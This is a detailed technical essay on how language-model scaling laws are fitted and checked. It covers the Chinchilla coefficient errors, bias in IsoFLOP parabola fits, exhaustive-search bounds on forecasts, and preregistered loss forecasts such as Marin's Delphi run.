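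The algorithm was L-BFGS-B with its default settings. In the Python library SciPy, one of these defaults stops the search once the slope in every direction is below 0.00001. DeepMind had set the Huber boundary at 0.001, which also limits how much each run can contribute to the slope. When the search adjusts the logarithm of E, for example, the slope of the average loss can never exceed 0.001, only 100 times the stopping threshold. The slope of the summed loss over 400 runs can reach 0.4, or 40,000 times the threshold. A search that minimizes the average can therefore stop and report success while it is still some way from the best fit.

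Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's four lead authors, publicly confirmed the error. When Epoch AI's team deliberately repeated it in fitting their recovered data, they got DeepMind's published coefficients. This result is better evidence than any of their significance tests, because it identifies the fault and suggests that the recovered data are accurate enough.

Starting from thousands of initial guesses didn't prevent DeepMind's error, because every search used the same stopping rule. Summing the penalties instead of averaging them, or tightening the thresholds, would have fixed it. Mlodozeniec and Frei used an averaged loss with default settings to represent common practice in 2026. They fitted four sets of runs this way, including Epoch AI's recovered data and runs from Llama 3, and the results were 2% to 180% above the lowest possible fitting loss.

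### An interval that would need 600,000 runs

The Chinchilla paper gives a = 0.46 for the parametric fit, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. The estimate lies outside its own interval, which should have been a warning. The interval's narrowness should have been another, because the interval for the IsoFLOP method in the same table runs from 0.462 to 0.534 and is about 70 times as wide.

Hoffmann and colleagues computed these intervals by bootstrapping, or repeating the fit on random samples of the data to see how much the result varies. They drew 100 samples, each containing 80% of the runs, and reported the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples of 240 runs, allowing the same run to appear more than once, and got a standard error of 0.018 for a. An 80% interval is about 2.56 standard errors wide, so theirs is about 0.046 wide. Besiroglu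 and colleagues rounded this up to 0.05, which is 50 times the width of Hoffmann and colleagues' interval.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That is 600,000 runs (240 × 2,500), whereas DeepMind reported just over 400. Besiroglu and colleagues print the product as 240 × 2,116, which is only about 508,000. The 2,116 is 46², from the unrounded width. DeepMind's endpoints are rounded too, so the real width could have been close to 0.002. Even at that width, the interval would need about 127,000 runs.

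DeepMind would have had hundreds of thousands of data points if it had used losses from throughout each run. But losses from the same run are strongly correlated, so they carry much less information than the same number of losses from separate runs. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of 500 runs with 1,000 recorded losses each. With a correlation of 0.5 within each run, these 500,000 losses carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

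Sun and Xiao offer a simpler explanation. They reproduced a very narrow interval by starting each bootstrap fit from the solution for the full dataset, which is a common way to save time. If the search also stops too easily, each fit hardly moves from that starting point, so all 100 samples give almost the same answer. When they refitted each sample independently, the interval was about 0.045 wide. The sampling itself can't be the main problem, because even if DeepMind drew its 80% samples without replacement, their heavy overlap would understate the spread only by a factor of about two.

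### Rounded exponents and the wrong model size

Copying DeepMind's formula from the paper introduces a second error, caused by rounding. The paper's source file gives β as 0.2849, which the published text correctly rounds to 0.28. But the exponent applies to a very large number, so the small difference matters. At 100 billion tokens, it makes the data penalty too large by a factor of (10^11)^0.0049, or about 1.13. This adds 0.04 nats to the predicted loss, so rounding may account for much of the average error of 0.05 in Epoch AI's comparison.

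DeepMind seems to have used the unrounded exponents itself. Its appendix recommends 4.1 trillion tokens for a model with 67 billion parameters, which is close to the 4.4 trillion that the unrounded exponents give. The printed exponents give 7.3 trillion.

The table shows the optimal model implied by each set of coefficients for a budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, which is Chinchilla's training compute by the 6ND rule. These values are calculated from the published coefficients using N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and don't appear in either paper. The last column uses the refit to estimate how much worse each model would be than the best one for that budget.

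| Coefficients | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extra loss according to the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, unrounded | 40.7 billion | 2.41 trillion | 59 | 0.003 nats |
| DeepMind, as printed | 32.5 billion | 3.02 trillion | 93 | 0.007 nats |
| Epoch AI's refit | 73.0 billion | 1.34 trillion | 18 | 0 |

Besiroglu and colleagues give the best ratio of training tokens to parameters as about 70 under DeepMind's fit and about 20 under their own. The figure of 70 depends on the compute budget, because the best ratio rises with compute under DeepMind's coefficients.

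The refit's coefficients need the same care. One version of the formula in Epoch AI's paper has A = 514.0, B = 2115.2, and exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.37. At this budget, this version gives 14 tokens per parameter instead of 18.

The fitting error changes the recommended model size a lot but hardly affects the loss. According to the refit, matching the loss of the best model would take about 13% more compute with the 40.7-billion-parameter model and about 26% more with the model size from the printed exponents. Data is the bigger practical problem, since the printed formula requires more than twice as many tokens as the refit. The gap also grows with scale. At 10^26 FLOP, DeepMind's unrounded coefficients give 93 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives 16.

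The refit doesn't determine the ratio precisely at that scale either. Besiroglu and colleagues say their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

### What survived

DeepMind's other two methods, which don't use the faulty search, gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. The corrected third method gives 0.51 ± 0.02, so all three now agree better than they did in the original paper. The third method had recommended smaller models mostly because of a software problem. DeepMind noticed the difference and reasonably attributed it to the slight bend in the data, arguing that the Huber function treated the small runs as outliers and gave more weight to the large ones, where the best model size grows more slowly.

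The fitting error did not affect the Chinchilla model itself either. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best size for their budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they chose the upper end partly because of how much data they had. That put the model close to the corrected optimum.

However, Chinchilla's win over Gopher is only weak evidence about which coefficients are right. The refit's formula puts Gopher's loss about 0.026 nats above the lowest possible for Chinchilla's budget. It puts the 40.7-billion-parameter model's loss only 0.003 nats above that minimum, so that model should have beaten Gopher by almost as much.

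### Later work that used the faulty coefficients

People who used only the 20-to-1 rule were safe. The trouble was for those who needed the full formula, usually because they wanted to predict the loss of models that weren't compute-optimal. Besiroglu and colleagues list several examples:

- Nikhil Sardana and others used it to work out how much longer to train a small model that will serve many users.
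- Faiz and others used it to weigh a model's carbon footprint against its loss.
- Corrêa and others used it to choose the size and training time of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model.
- A widely read blog post by nostalgebraist, *chinchilla's wild implications*, used it to argue that developers might run out of training text.

Epoch AI had used the same values to estimate an upper limit on the compute needed for AI that could replace human researchers. Its researchers Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson used them to study the trade-off between using compute to train a model and using it to run one, and David Owen used them in trying to predict benchmark scores.

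Epoch AI's team said that many of these results might need revising, but didn't recalculate them. In some cases, the likely direction of the error is clear. At Chinchilla's size and data, DeepMind's unrounded coefficients make the data penalty 1.7 times the size penalty, while the refit makes the two almost equal. Doubling Chinchilla's data would lower the loss by 0.025 nats under the original fit, about 50% more than the 0.017 under the refit. The original coefficients therefore overstate the value of extra data at that point, which favours training small models for longer and makes a shortage of text look worse.

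### Errors that a new fit can't find

A re-analysis can show that a formula doesn't match the data or that a confidence interval is too narrow. It can also test how much the answer depends on errors in the inputs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) did this for DeepMind's model sizes in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They calculated the parameter counts of 50 models from the published widths and depths, and every count differed from the reported one, by 3.6% to 15.2%. Changing one factor in the standard formula from 4 to 5 made 44 of the 50 match, so DeepMind may have counted something that the standard formula leaves out.

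The discrepancy made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues used Epoch AI's code to refit the law with each set of sizes and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. If every size is wrong by the same factor, only A changes. Adding the same number of parameters to every model also changes α, because it alters small models by a much larger proportion. When they added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at its refitted value, that moves the allocation exponent from 0.65 to 0.43. A constant offset like this is a simplified version of what happened when OpenAI left the embeddings and the head out of its counts.

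But all of these tests take the losses as given. If DeepMind had tuned its small models badly, the excess loss would appear in the figure and the recovered data, and would affect every refit. When Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's faulty recipe, it gave an almost perfect fit, so a re-analysis of those runs would have confirmed the wrong exponent.

The figure may also be incomplete. Epoch AI recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs that DeepMind reported, and nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether the missing ones would change the result. The five high-loss runs may have failed because of unsuitable training settings, which would be a good reason to drop them, or the formula may be wrong when a model has far too little data. Readers can't tell from the figure which explanation is right.

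## Simulated data and exhaustive search: what the curve fit itself can get wrong

Researchers can compare two fits to real training runs, but they can't tell how far either is from the true coefficients, which are unknown. In a simulation, they choose the coefficients themselves. They use the formula to calculate losses for a grid of model sizes and token counts, fit those losses as if they were measurements, and compare the fitted coefficients with the ones they chose. If the simulated losses contain no noise, any error comes from the fitting method. Adding random noise and repeating the fit thousands of times shows how often the method produces large errors. Simulations can't show whether real models follow the formula, because the formula generated the simulated losses.

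### Why a parabola misses the lowest point

Czech and colleagues used simulations to test the IsoFLOP method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes its lowest point as the best model size. They simulated five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 15 model sizes at each, centred on the true optimum. When the exponents α and β were both 0.31, the method recovered the optimum almost exactly. With the rounded exponents from the Chinchilla paper, 0.34 and 0.28, it underestimated the optimal number of tokens, even though the data were perfect.

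The error comes from the shape of the loss curve. Let w = ln(N/N_opt), so that w is zero at the best model size and positive for larger models. At a fixed budget, the size penalty shrinks as e^(−αw) and the data penalty grows as e^(βw). At the optimum, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. Calling that common value S gives:

L = E + S·[e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β]

Close to the optimum, this is approximately:

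L ≈ constant + S·[(α+β)/2 · w² + (β²−α²)/6 · w³]

A parabola can match the w² term but not the w³ term. If α = β, the w³ term is zero and the curve is symmetric. If α is larger, the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones, so the best-fitting parabola has its lowest point at a model that is too large. For 15 evenly spaced sizes (on a log scale) from 1/k to k times the optimum, the shift works out at roughly:

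w ≈ 0.114·(α−β)·(ln k)²

This agrees well with the simulated errors Czech and colleagues report. The table shows how far the recommended number of tokens falls below the true optimum at 10^24 FLOP.

| Model sizes at each budget | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times the optimum | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 times | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 1/8 to 8 times | 2.9% | 13.9% |
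| 1/16 to 16 times | 5.1% | 23.1% |

A larger budget changes S but not the shape of the curve, so the shift is the same at every budget. The recommended sizes are therefore all off by the same factor, but the allocation exponent is still correct.

For text models, this error is too small to worry about. Training at the wrong size wastes about (α+β)/2 · w² of the compute, so the 2.9% error wastes about 0.03%, and even the 23.1% error wastes only about 2%.

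### Grids centred in the wrong place

Nobody knows the best model size before running the experiment, so real grids are rarely centred on it. On an off-centre grid, even a symmetric curve looks lopsided, and the fitted parabola's lowest point moves towards the middle of the grid. In one simulation with α = β, Czech and colleagues centred every grid at three times the optimal number of tokens. With sizes covering a factor of 8 in each direction, the method estimated the optimum at 10^24 FLOP as 419.0 billion tokens, 2.6% above the true value of 408.2 billion.

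A narrow grid makes this error worse because few of its runs are near the optimum, but widening the grid increases the error from unequal exponents, so no width avoids both.

The fitted exponent is still correct if every grid is off-centre by the same factor, but not if the factor changes with compute. Czech and colleagues simulated grids that were centred on the true optimum at 10^17 FLOP and drifted to three times the optimal number of tokens by 10^21. This distorted the exponent, so the forecast error grew as they extrapolated further. On the loss surface with very unequal exponents, the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP was up to 35% too high. A researcher could easily produce this drift by placing the grids using an earlier scaling law whose exponent was wrong by about 0.12. The IsoFLOP curves published for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek all show signs of grids that are off-centre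 by amounts that vary between compute budgets.

### Refitting Llama 3's runs

To see how this might affect a real developer, Czech and colleagues recovered the points from Meta's IsoFLOP figure for Llama 3. The data cover 133 runs at ten compute budgets, up to 10^22 FLOP. Fitting parabolas to them gave a data exponent b of 0.5368, which matches Meta's published 0.537. They then fitted the full five-coefficient formula to the same runs and compared the two fits' recommendations at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the training compute of Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model. That is 3,800 times the largest budget in the data.

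The optimal token count from the parabolas was about 60% higher than from the direct fit. By the direct fit's formula, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the budget. The (α+β)/2 · w² rule gives about the same figure for a 60% difference in tokens and exponents near Chinchilla's.

Czech and colleagues estimate that the waste costs $1.4 million, assuming that Nvidia H100 chips run at 50% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. This estimate looks too low by a factor of two. An H100's peak is about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second for ordinary (dense) calculations in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training. At half that speed, the wasted compute of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP takes 1.4 million chip-hours and costs $2.8 million. Getting $1.4 million requires a peak near 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which Nvidia lists for matrices with half their entries set to zero in a fixed pattern.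 Language-model training doesn't normally use such matrices. The paper's 90% interval, $412,000 to $2.9 million, would also double. The 6.5% figure doesn't depend on the chips' speed or price.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows the true optimum for Llama 3, so the 6.5% measures a disagreement between two fits. Czech and colleagues also simulated a Llama 3-like surface with narrow, drifting grids, where the parabolas wasted only 0.2% of the budget. The exponents on that surface are nearly equal (β/α is about 0.97), so the w³ term can explain almost none of the real gap. They conclude that Meta's actual grids had worse problems than the simulated ones. That may be right, but noise or a real departure from the Chinchilla formula could also make the two methods disagree, especially over a 3,800-fold extrapolation.

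The best evidence for their explanation comes from filtering the data. For each parabola, they measured the distance from its lowest point to the nearer end of the grid, and removed runs that lay much further out than that. They also removed isolated outliers, and dropped whole budgets if the losses didn't form a clear U shape or if fewer than six runs remained. After this, the parabolas and the direct fit gave nearly the same answer for Llama 3, and most of the improvement came from the filters for off-centre runs and weak U shapes. Researchers who prefer parabolas can apply these filters without extra compute, although the filter for off-centre runs relies on the parabola's own lowest point, which may be wrong.

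On the Chinchilla data, filtering cut the apparent waste only from 37.9% to 12.5%, and some of that waste may come from the direct fit they used as the reference. When they tested their software on 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, direct fits gave an allocation exponent a between 0.557 and 0.567. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.513 from 240 runs, with a standard error of about 0.02. The two teams used different subsets of the runs, and most of the 217-run fits used squared error instead of the Huber loss. If choices like these can move the exponent by 0.05, the direct fit isn't a very reliable reference for judging parabolas.

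The waste from fitting parabolas could be larger for models that handle more than text, because their exponents often differ more. In simulations with narrow, drifting grids, Czech and colleagues found 8.0% waste for a model of audio and text and 10.1% for a mixture-of-experts model of text and images.

### Searching over two coefficients instead of five

The direct fit avoids the parabola but requires a search over five coefficients. In one noise-free example, Czech and colleagues found that the fitting error curved about 3.5 × 10^11 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. Moving in the flattest directions changed almost nothing but A and B. A search can therefore settle the exponents, then stop with A and B still wrong because further steps barely reduce the error.

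Their replacement relies on the fact that, once α and β are fixed, the formula is just a weighted sum:

L = E·1 + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

For each (α, β) pair in a grid, the program solves for the best E, A and B directly by least squares, and it then refines the best pair. The method is called VPNLS, for variable projection with non-negative least squares. In the same example, the ratio of steepest to flattest curvature fell to about 11. A grid of 1,024 starting points has 32 values for each exponent if it covers only α and β, but only four values for each coefficient if it covers all five.

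They compared VPNLS with four other methods on simulated noisy data with very unequal exponents and drifting grids. The true allocation exponent a was 0.25. They fitted 9,216 datasets with each method and recorded each method's worst result, since a developer normally runs a scaling study only once.

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| IsoFLOP parabolas | 716% |
| Direct fit from one random start | 296% |
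| Direct fit to the losses, many starts | 74% |
| Direct fit to the logarithms of the losses, many starts | 44% |
| VPNLS | 34% |

Even the best method could therefore return an exponent anywhere between about 0.17 and 0.33. The test was deliberately harsh. Some datasets had only two budgets with four runs each, and the noise ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 nats, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 in the real experiments examined. The difference between 44% and 34% doesn't mean much, since typical accuracy was about the same. Parabolas did worse even under conditions chosen to suit them, with equal exponents, perfectly centred grids and realistic noise. The variance of their estimates was about eight times as large, so they would need roughly eight times as many runs for the same precision.

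Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that VPNLS relies on squared errors in the raw losses, and that its shortcut doesn't work with the usual Huber function applied to logarithms. In their experience, which they describe as anecdotal, the Huber version extrapolates better.

### How exhaustive search bounds the best possible fit

A search from many starting points returns the best fit it found, without showing how much better another fit could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei address this with branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of possible coefficients at once. It has four steps:

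1. Rewrite the formula so that raising any coefficient can only raise the predicted losses. They do this by replacing each exponent α with e^(−α) and measuring each penalty relative to the smallest model or dataset in the grid.
2. Take a box of coefficients, meaning a range for each one. The corner with all the lowest values gives the smallest possible prediction for every run, and the opposite corner gives the largest.
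3. Compare each measured loss with that range. If it falls outside, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Combining these unavoidable errors gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
4. Discard the box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, cut it in half along its widest side and repeat.

The search stops when the best fit found is within a chosen margin of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes. No fit within the original limits can then beat it by more than that margin. The same approach can find the highest and lowest forecasts among all fits nearly as good as the best one.

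The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Certifying a single fit of the five-coefficient formula is practical, but certifying the range of forecasts at a tight margin exceeded the team's computing budget, so they could do it only for a three-coefficient formula.

### Two nearly equal fits, 75 times apart

Mlodozeniec and Frei's main example uses ten simulated losses at compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% noise. They fitted L = E + A·C^(−α), where C is training compute. Two fits had fitting losses that differed by less than 0.12%, and both were certified by the search to be within 1% of the best possible fitting loss. Yet at 300 times the largest fitted budget, the compute required to reach the same loss was 74.6 times as high on one curve as on the other.

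They designed the example to have this problem. The true law has no irreducible loss and is made of two power laws, with an exponent of 0.474 at low compute and 0.331 above about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The fitted formula can't represent this change in exponent, so the irreducible-loss term, E, accounts for the flattening instead. E is high in some near-best fits and lower in others.

Because the true law is known, the range can also be checked against it. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the fits within 1% of the best predict losses from 0.12 to 0.24, but the published equation for the true law gives about 0.045. Even the lowest loss in the certified range is more than twice the true value. The range missed the true value because the search's guarantee covers only curves of the chosen form, and the true law has a different form.

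### What the ranges on real runs mean

Mlodozeniec and Frei then examined four real grids: the recovered Chinchilla runs, the Llama 3 runs, 149 runs from Apple, and 81 runs from Delphi, a set of open models from the Marin project. For each grid, they made a standard Chinchilla-style fit from 3,125 starting points, then searched for the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves that fitted the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest fitted budget, the compute needed for a given loss differed between those two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the grid. The Marin project's own forecast over a similar distance later held up well.

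These factors sound large partly because loss falls so slowly with compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted exponents, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the reducible loss by a factor of about 1.6, and a 146-fold difference changes it by a factor of about 2.4. At Chinchilla's scale, a factor of 1.6 is less than 0.1 nats, which is still enough to mislead someone planning a large run.

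These ranges are not confidence intervals, which should include the curves that the data can't reasonably rule out. With squared errors, five coefficients and 240 runs, the usual 95% region contains fits with errors up to about 4.8% above the minimum, so a 1% margin would be too narrow. In the ten-point example, with three coefficients, the 95% region would include fits with up to nearly three times the smallest squared error, so those ten points constrain the fit even less than the 74.6-fold gap suggests.

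On the real grids, the problem can go the other way. Each has 81 to 149 runs, so the edge of the 95% region is about 8% to 15% above the minimum if errors are squared, or about 4% to 7% if they count in proportion to their size, as most do under the usual Huber setting. But Mlodozeniec and Frei set the cut-off at whatever loss the standard fit reached, which was 2% above the minimum on one grid and 180% above it on another. The 2% cut-off leaves out plausible curves, and the 180% cut-off includes many that are clearly inconsistent with the data.

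In Besiroglu and colleagues' tests, DeepMind's unrounded coefficients look almost as good as the refit when plotted against the 240 recovered runs, but their log-likelihood is 42 units lower, which corresponds to typical errors about 19% larger. If DeepMind's coefficients were as good as the refit, the chance of a gap this large would be about 1 in 10^16. By the same measure, a fit 180% above the minimum would be more than 80 units worse even on the smallest of the four grids.

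The standard fits were also worse than they needed to be. Like DeepMind's original search, they used the average of the Huber penalties and the default stopping rules. On the Chinchilla data, errors average around 0.5% of the loss, so the smallest possible average penalty is only about 4 × 10^−6. With values that small, the default rules can stop the search when the penalty could still fall by a large fraction. On Llama 3, the fit from 32 starting points was better than the one from 3,125.

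Part of each 14- to 146-fold range therefore comes from a known software setting that is easy to fix. A fairer test would correct that setting, then include every fit within the 95% margin for each grid. Nobody has published such ranges for these four grids. They might still be wide, because the published ranges come from a local search that could have missed more extreme curves, and because the 95% margin would be wider than 2% on the grid with the best standard fit.

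### Choosing the formula

All the ranges above assume that the Chinchilla formula is right. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, the conference version of their survey, list the choice of equation among the decisions that can change a study's conclusions. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested this choice by fitting six formulas to five published grids of language-model runs. Their own formula has eight coefficients:

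L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

Here a is a fitted constant, not the allocation exponent. D is the number of distinct tokens, and T is the total number processed, including repeats. The first two terms of h are like the Chinchilla penalties for model size and data. The third represents overfitting and grows when a model is large relative to its distinct data. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is ln(32,000), or 10.37 nats. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀, while the Chinchilla formula predicts an infinite loss for a model with no data.

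For each grid, Bryant and Liu fitted the roughly 90% of runs that used the least compute and predicted the rest. They repeated this 200 times with random resamples of the fitted runs. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the loss. The last column shows how often the new formula was more accurate than its closest competitor on the same resample.

| Grid | Chinchilla formula | Closest rival | New formula | New formula ahead |
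|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 96% |
| Muennighoff and others (repeated data) | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 92% |
| Gadre and others (long training runs) | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 69% |
| Porian and colleagues | 9.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 62% |
| Farseer | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 80% |

On the Chinchilla grid, at a loss near 2.3 nats, the error falls from about 0.05 nats to 0.02, which matters much more than the parabola's w³ term. The result on the Porian grid is weaker, and every formula missed by more than 6%. Bryant and Liu chose those runs as a stand-in for OpenAI's unpublished data because the runs used an OpenAI-style learning-rate schedule. A better formula can't remove errors that come from how the models were trained.

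They call all these wins statistically significant, but their test treats the 200 resamples as 200 independent experiments. The resamples all come from one set of runs, and every fit predicts the same few large models. Drawing more resamples would make almost any majority look significant. A 62% win rate on one grid is better read as a slight preference. On the Gadre grid, the new formula's error ranged from 0.5% to 9.1% across resamples, which suggests that eight coefficients may be too many for that grid. The held-out runs also begin right above the fitted ones in compute, so predicting them is easier than forecasting at 300 times the largest budget.

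The upper limit L₀ could matter for anyone who works only with small models. If the new formula is right, a weak model's loss falls more slowly with compute than a pure power law predicts, because it is still close to L₀. With L₀ = 10.37 and E = 1.8, the slope of the reducible loss is about 37% too shallow at a loss of 5 nats and 8% too shallow at 2.5. A power law fitted to small runs would then overestimate the loss of large ones, even with perfect tuning and a perfect search.

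The ceiling by itself doesn't change the best split between model size and data, because the loss falls whenever h does. *Skaling* raises the sum of the two Chinchilla penalties to a fitted power, which leaves the best split unchanged for the same reason. The overfitting term does change the split, because it makes the value of extra data depend on model size. Farseer's formula has the same effect, because its exponents vary with model size. With either the overfitting term or Farseer's formula, the best model size is generally not an exact power of compute, so the allocation exponent measured at small budgets may not hold at large ones.

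## Forecasts of pretraining loss checked against larger runs

The most direct test of a scaling law is to write down the loss it predicts for a large model, then train the model and compare its loss with the prediction. A good fit to existing runs is weaker evidence, because the researcher has already seen the data and can change the formula or drop a few odd runs until the curve fits. Even without such adjustments, an almost perfect fit can have the wrong slope, as happened when Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's recipe.

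A team can also choose its forecast after the fact. If it tries ten reasonable fits and publishes a forecast only after the large run has finished, readers can't tell whether it picked the one that came closest. Registering the forecast publicly before the run rules this out, provided the team states the predicted loss, the planned run and the text on which it will measure the loss. Registration also makes failures harder to hide, because an abandoned run leaves a public forecast with no result.

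Forecasting loss gets harder as the extrapolation factor grows. The fitted exponent γ sets how fast reducible loss falls with compute. If γ is off by 0.01 and everything else is right, the predicted reducible loss will be off by about 2% over a tenfold extrapolation, 6% over a 300-fold one and 10% over a 10,000-fold one.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023 made this kind of forecast famous. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted

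L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The curve was used to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which wasn't in the training data. According to the report, OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results from it.

GPT-4's loss was close to the predicted curve, but the GPT-4 Technical Report describes the accuracy as high without giving an error. The plot also includes tiny models with far higher losses, so a 1% error would be hard to see, and 1% of the total loss can be a tenth of the reducible part. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, dataset and training method, so outsiders couldn't repeat the fit. It also published the forecast together with the result. The report is decent evidence that a loss curve can extrapolate 10,000-fold in compute when one team controls the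 whole training setup, but it doesn't establish how accurate such forecasts are.

OpenAI later published pretraining losses for a series of its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not have corrected the losses for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits it had little held-out text. The losses were measured on finished models, so readers would also need each model's compute and a forecast made beforehand to test a scaling law with them.

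### Testing a forecast without a large run

A researcher can run a version of the same test without extra training by leaving the largest runs out of the fit and predicting them from the rest. Of Porian and colleagues' recipes, only the one with tuned settings passed, because poorly tuned small runs bend the curve. The test can reveal a fault that a good fit hides, but not one that appears only beyond the largest run.

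Their 901-million-parameter model also tested a forecast, but of training settings. They extrapolated their rule for learning rate and batch size about eightfold in model size and more than 50-fold in compute. The predicted settings gave the lowest loss, but the closest alternative was only 0.004 nats worse, well within the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues reported. The check therefore shows only that the rule's settings were close to the best at that size, and it covered a single model at a single training length.

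### Delphi: a public forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model

The best-documented public forecast comes from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024 and whose full-time engineers now work for the nonprofit Open Athena. Marin's *About Delphi* describes its Delphi suite, which consists of a training recipe, models trained with it, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones. The team registered a forecast of the loss for the largest run, which had 25 billion parameters, 628 billion tokens and a budget of 10^23 FLOP. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

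The recipe avoids several faults that spoiled earlier measurements. The warmup is always 10% of the run, so it can't outlast the training of a small model, as OpenAI's did. The learning rate then stays constant until a linear decay over the last 20%. The optimizer, AdamH, is a version of Adam that keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value. This removes the need for weight decay, the main setting in dispute over Muon.

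A μP-style transfer rule sets the learning rate for each model size. A further correction multiplies that rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this correction divides the rate by about five.

This correction lowers the learning rate for longer runs, while Step Law raises it. Part of the difference comes from batch size, which Step Law increases as well. For a later and much larger run, Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, fits a rule in which the learning rate falls as the number of tokens to the power 0.35 and rises with the square root of the batch size. That rule, used with Step Law's batch sizes, would lower the learning rate by 13% for every tenfold increase in data, while Step Law would double it. The comparison is loose, because a learning rate has a different effect when the size of the weights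 is fixed, but it suggests that the best learning rate need not rise with data under every recipe.

The fit used groups of runs with equal compute, at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so the forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of about 330. The groups include model sizes far from the best for their budget. One model at the highest fitted budget, described in Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on only about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the 25-billion-parameter model. The team left further runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP out of the fit to test the law over shorter extrapolations, and released models trained from several random seeds.

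### How large an error of 0.2% is

Forecast errors look small when expressed as a percentage of total loss, because most of that loss is irreducible. A forecaster who knew only the irreducible loss and used it as the prediction might be off by only 10%.

For a model of Delphi's size and training length, the refit of the Chinchilla data by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.03 nats, of which 0.22 is reducible. Delphi used different text and a different tokenizer, so its actual losses will differ, but the reducible share is probably similar.

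| Error in total loss | In nats | Share of reducible loss | Compute needed to reach a forecast that was too low by this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.004 | 2% | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 0.020 | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 4% | 0.081 | 37% | 14 times |

Delphi's error is therefore about 2% of the reducible loss, or 1.3% with DeepMind's original coefficients, which have a lower floor. Under the refit, the reducible loss should fall by about 0.39 nats between the top of the fitted range and the final run, so the forecast of that drop was accurate to about 1%. This is excellent even after the conversion. It may include some luck, since 0.004 nats is only a fifth of the seed-to-seed variation that Kaplan and colleagues reported, although larger models and better measurement could have made Delphi's variation smaller.

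But an accurate loss forecast doesn't confirm each coefficient. If the fitted irreducible loss is slightly too high and the exponent slightly too steep, the two errors can cancel at one budget but cause a visible miss in the forecast at a larger one. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves fitting these runs almost equally well can diverge widely when extrapolated this far. The result is also weak evidence about the compute-optimal model size because, under the refit, a model of twice the optimal size would finish with a loss only 0.007 nats higher, or 0.3% of the total. To test the allocation exponent at 10^23 FLOP, Marin would have to train models of several sizes at that budget, which scaling laws are meant to make unnecessary.

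The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the compute range of the fitted runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies the same approach to midtraining, a stage of further training on selected data, and measures loss on mathematical text. It fits runs from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and predicts others at 10^21 and 10^22. The predictions get worse when the fit leaves out the largest of the small runs. If the range shrinks much further, the fit breaks down because the data can't separate the irreducible loss from the exponent.

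### Beating a forecast is also an error

Delphi's models are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. Marin next registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, trained on a trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 10^23 FLOP, close to that of the largest Delphi run.

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252, and a summary published with the post says the model's final loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of the forecast. Together, these statements place the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

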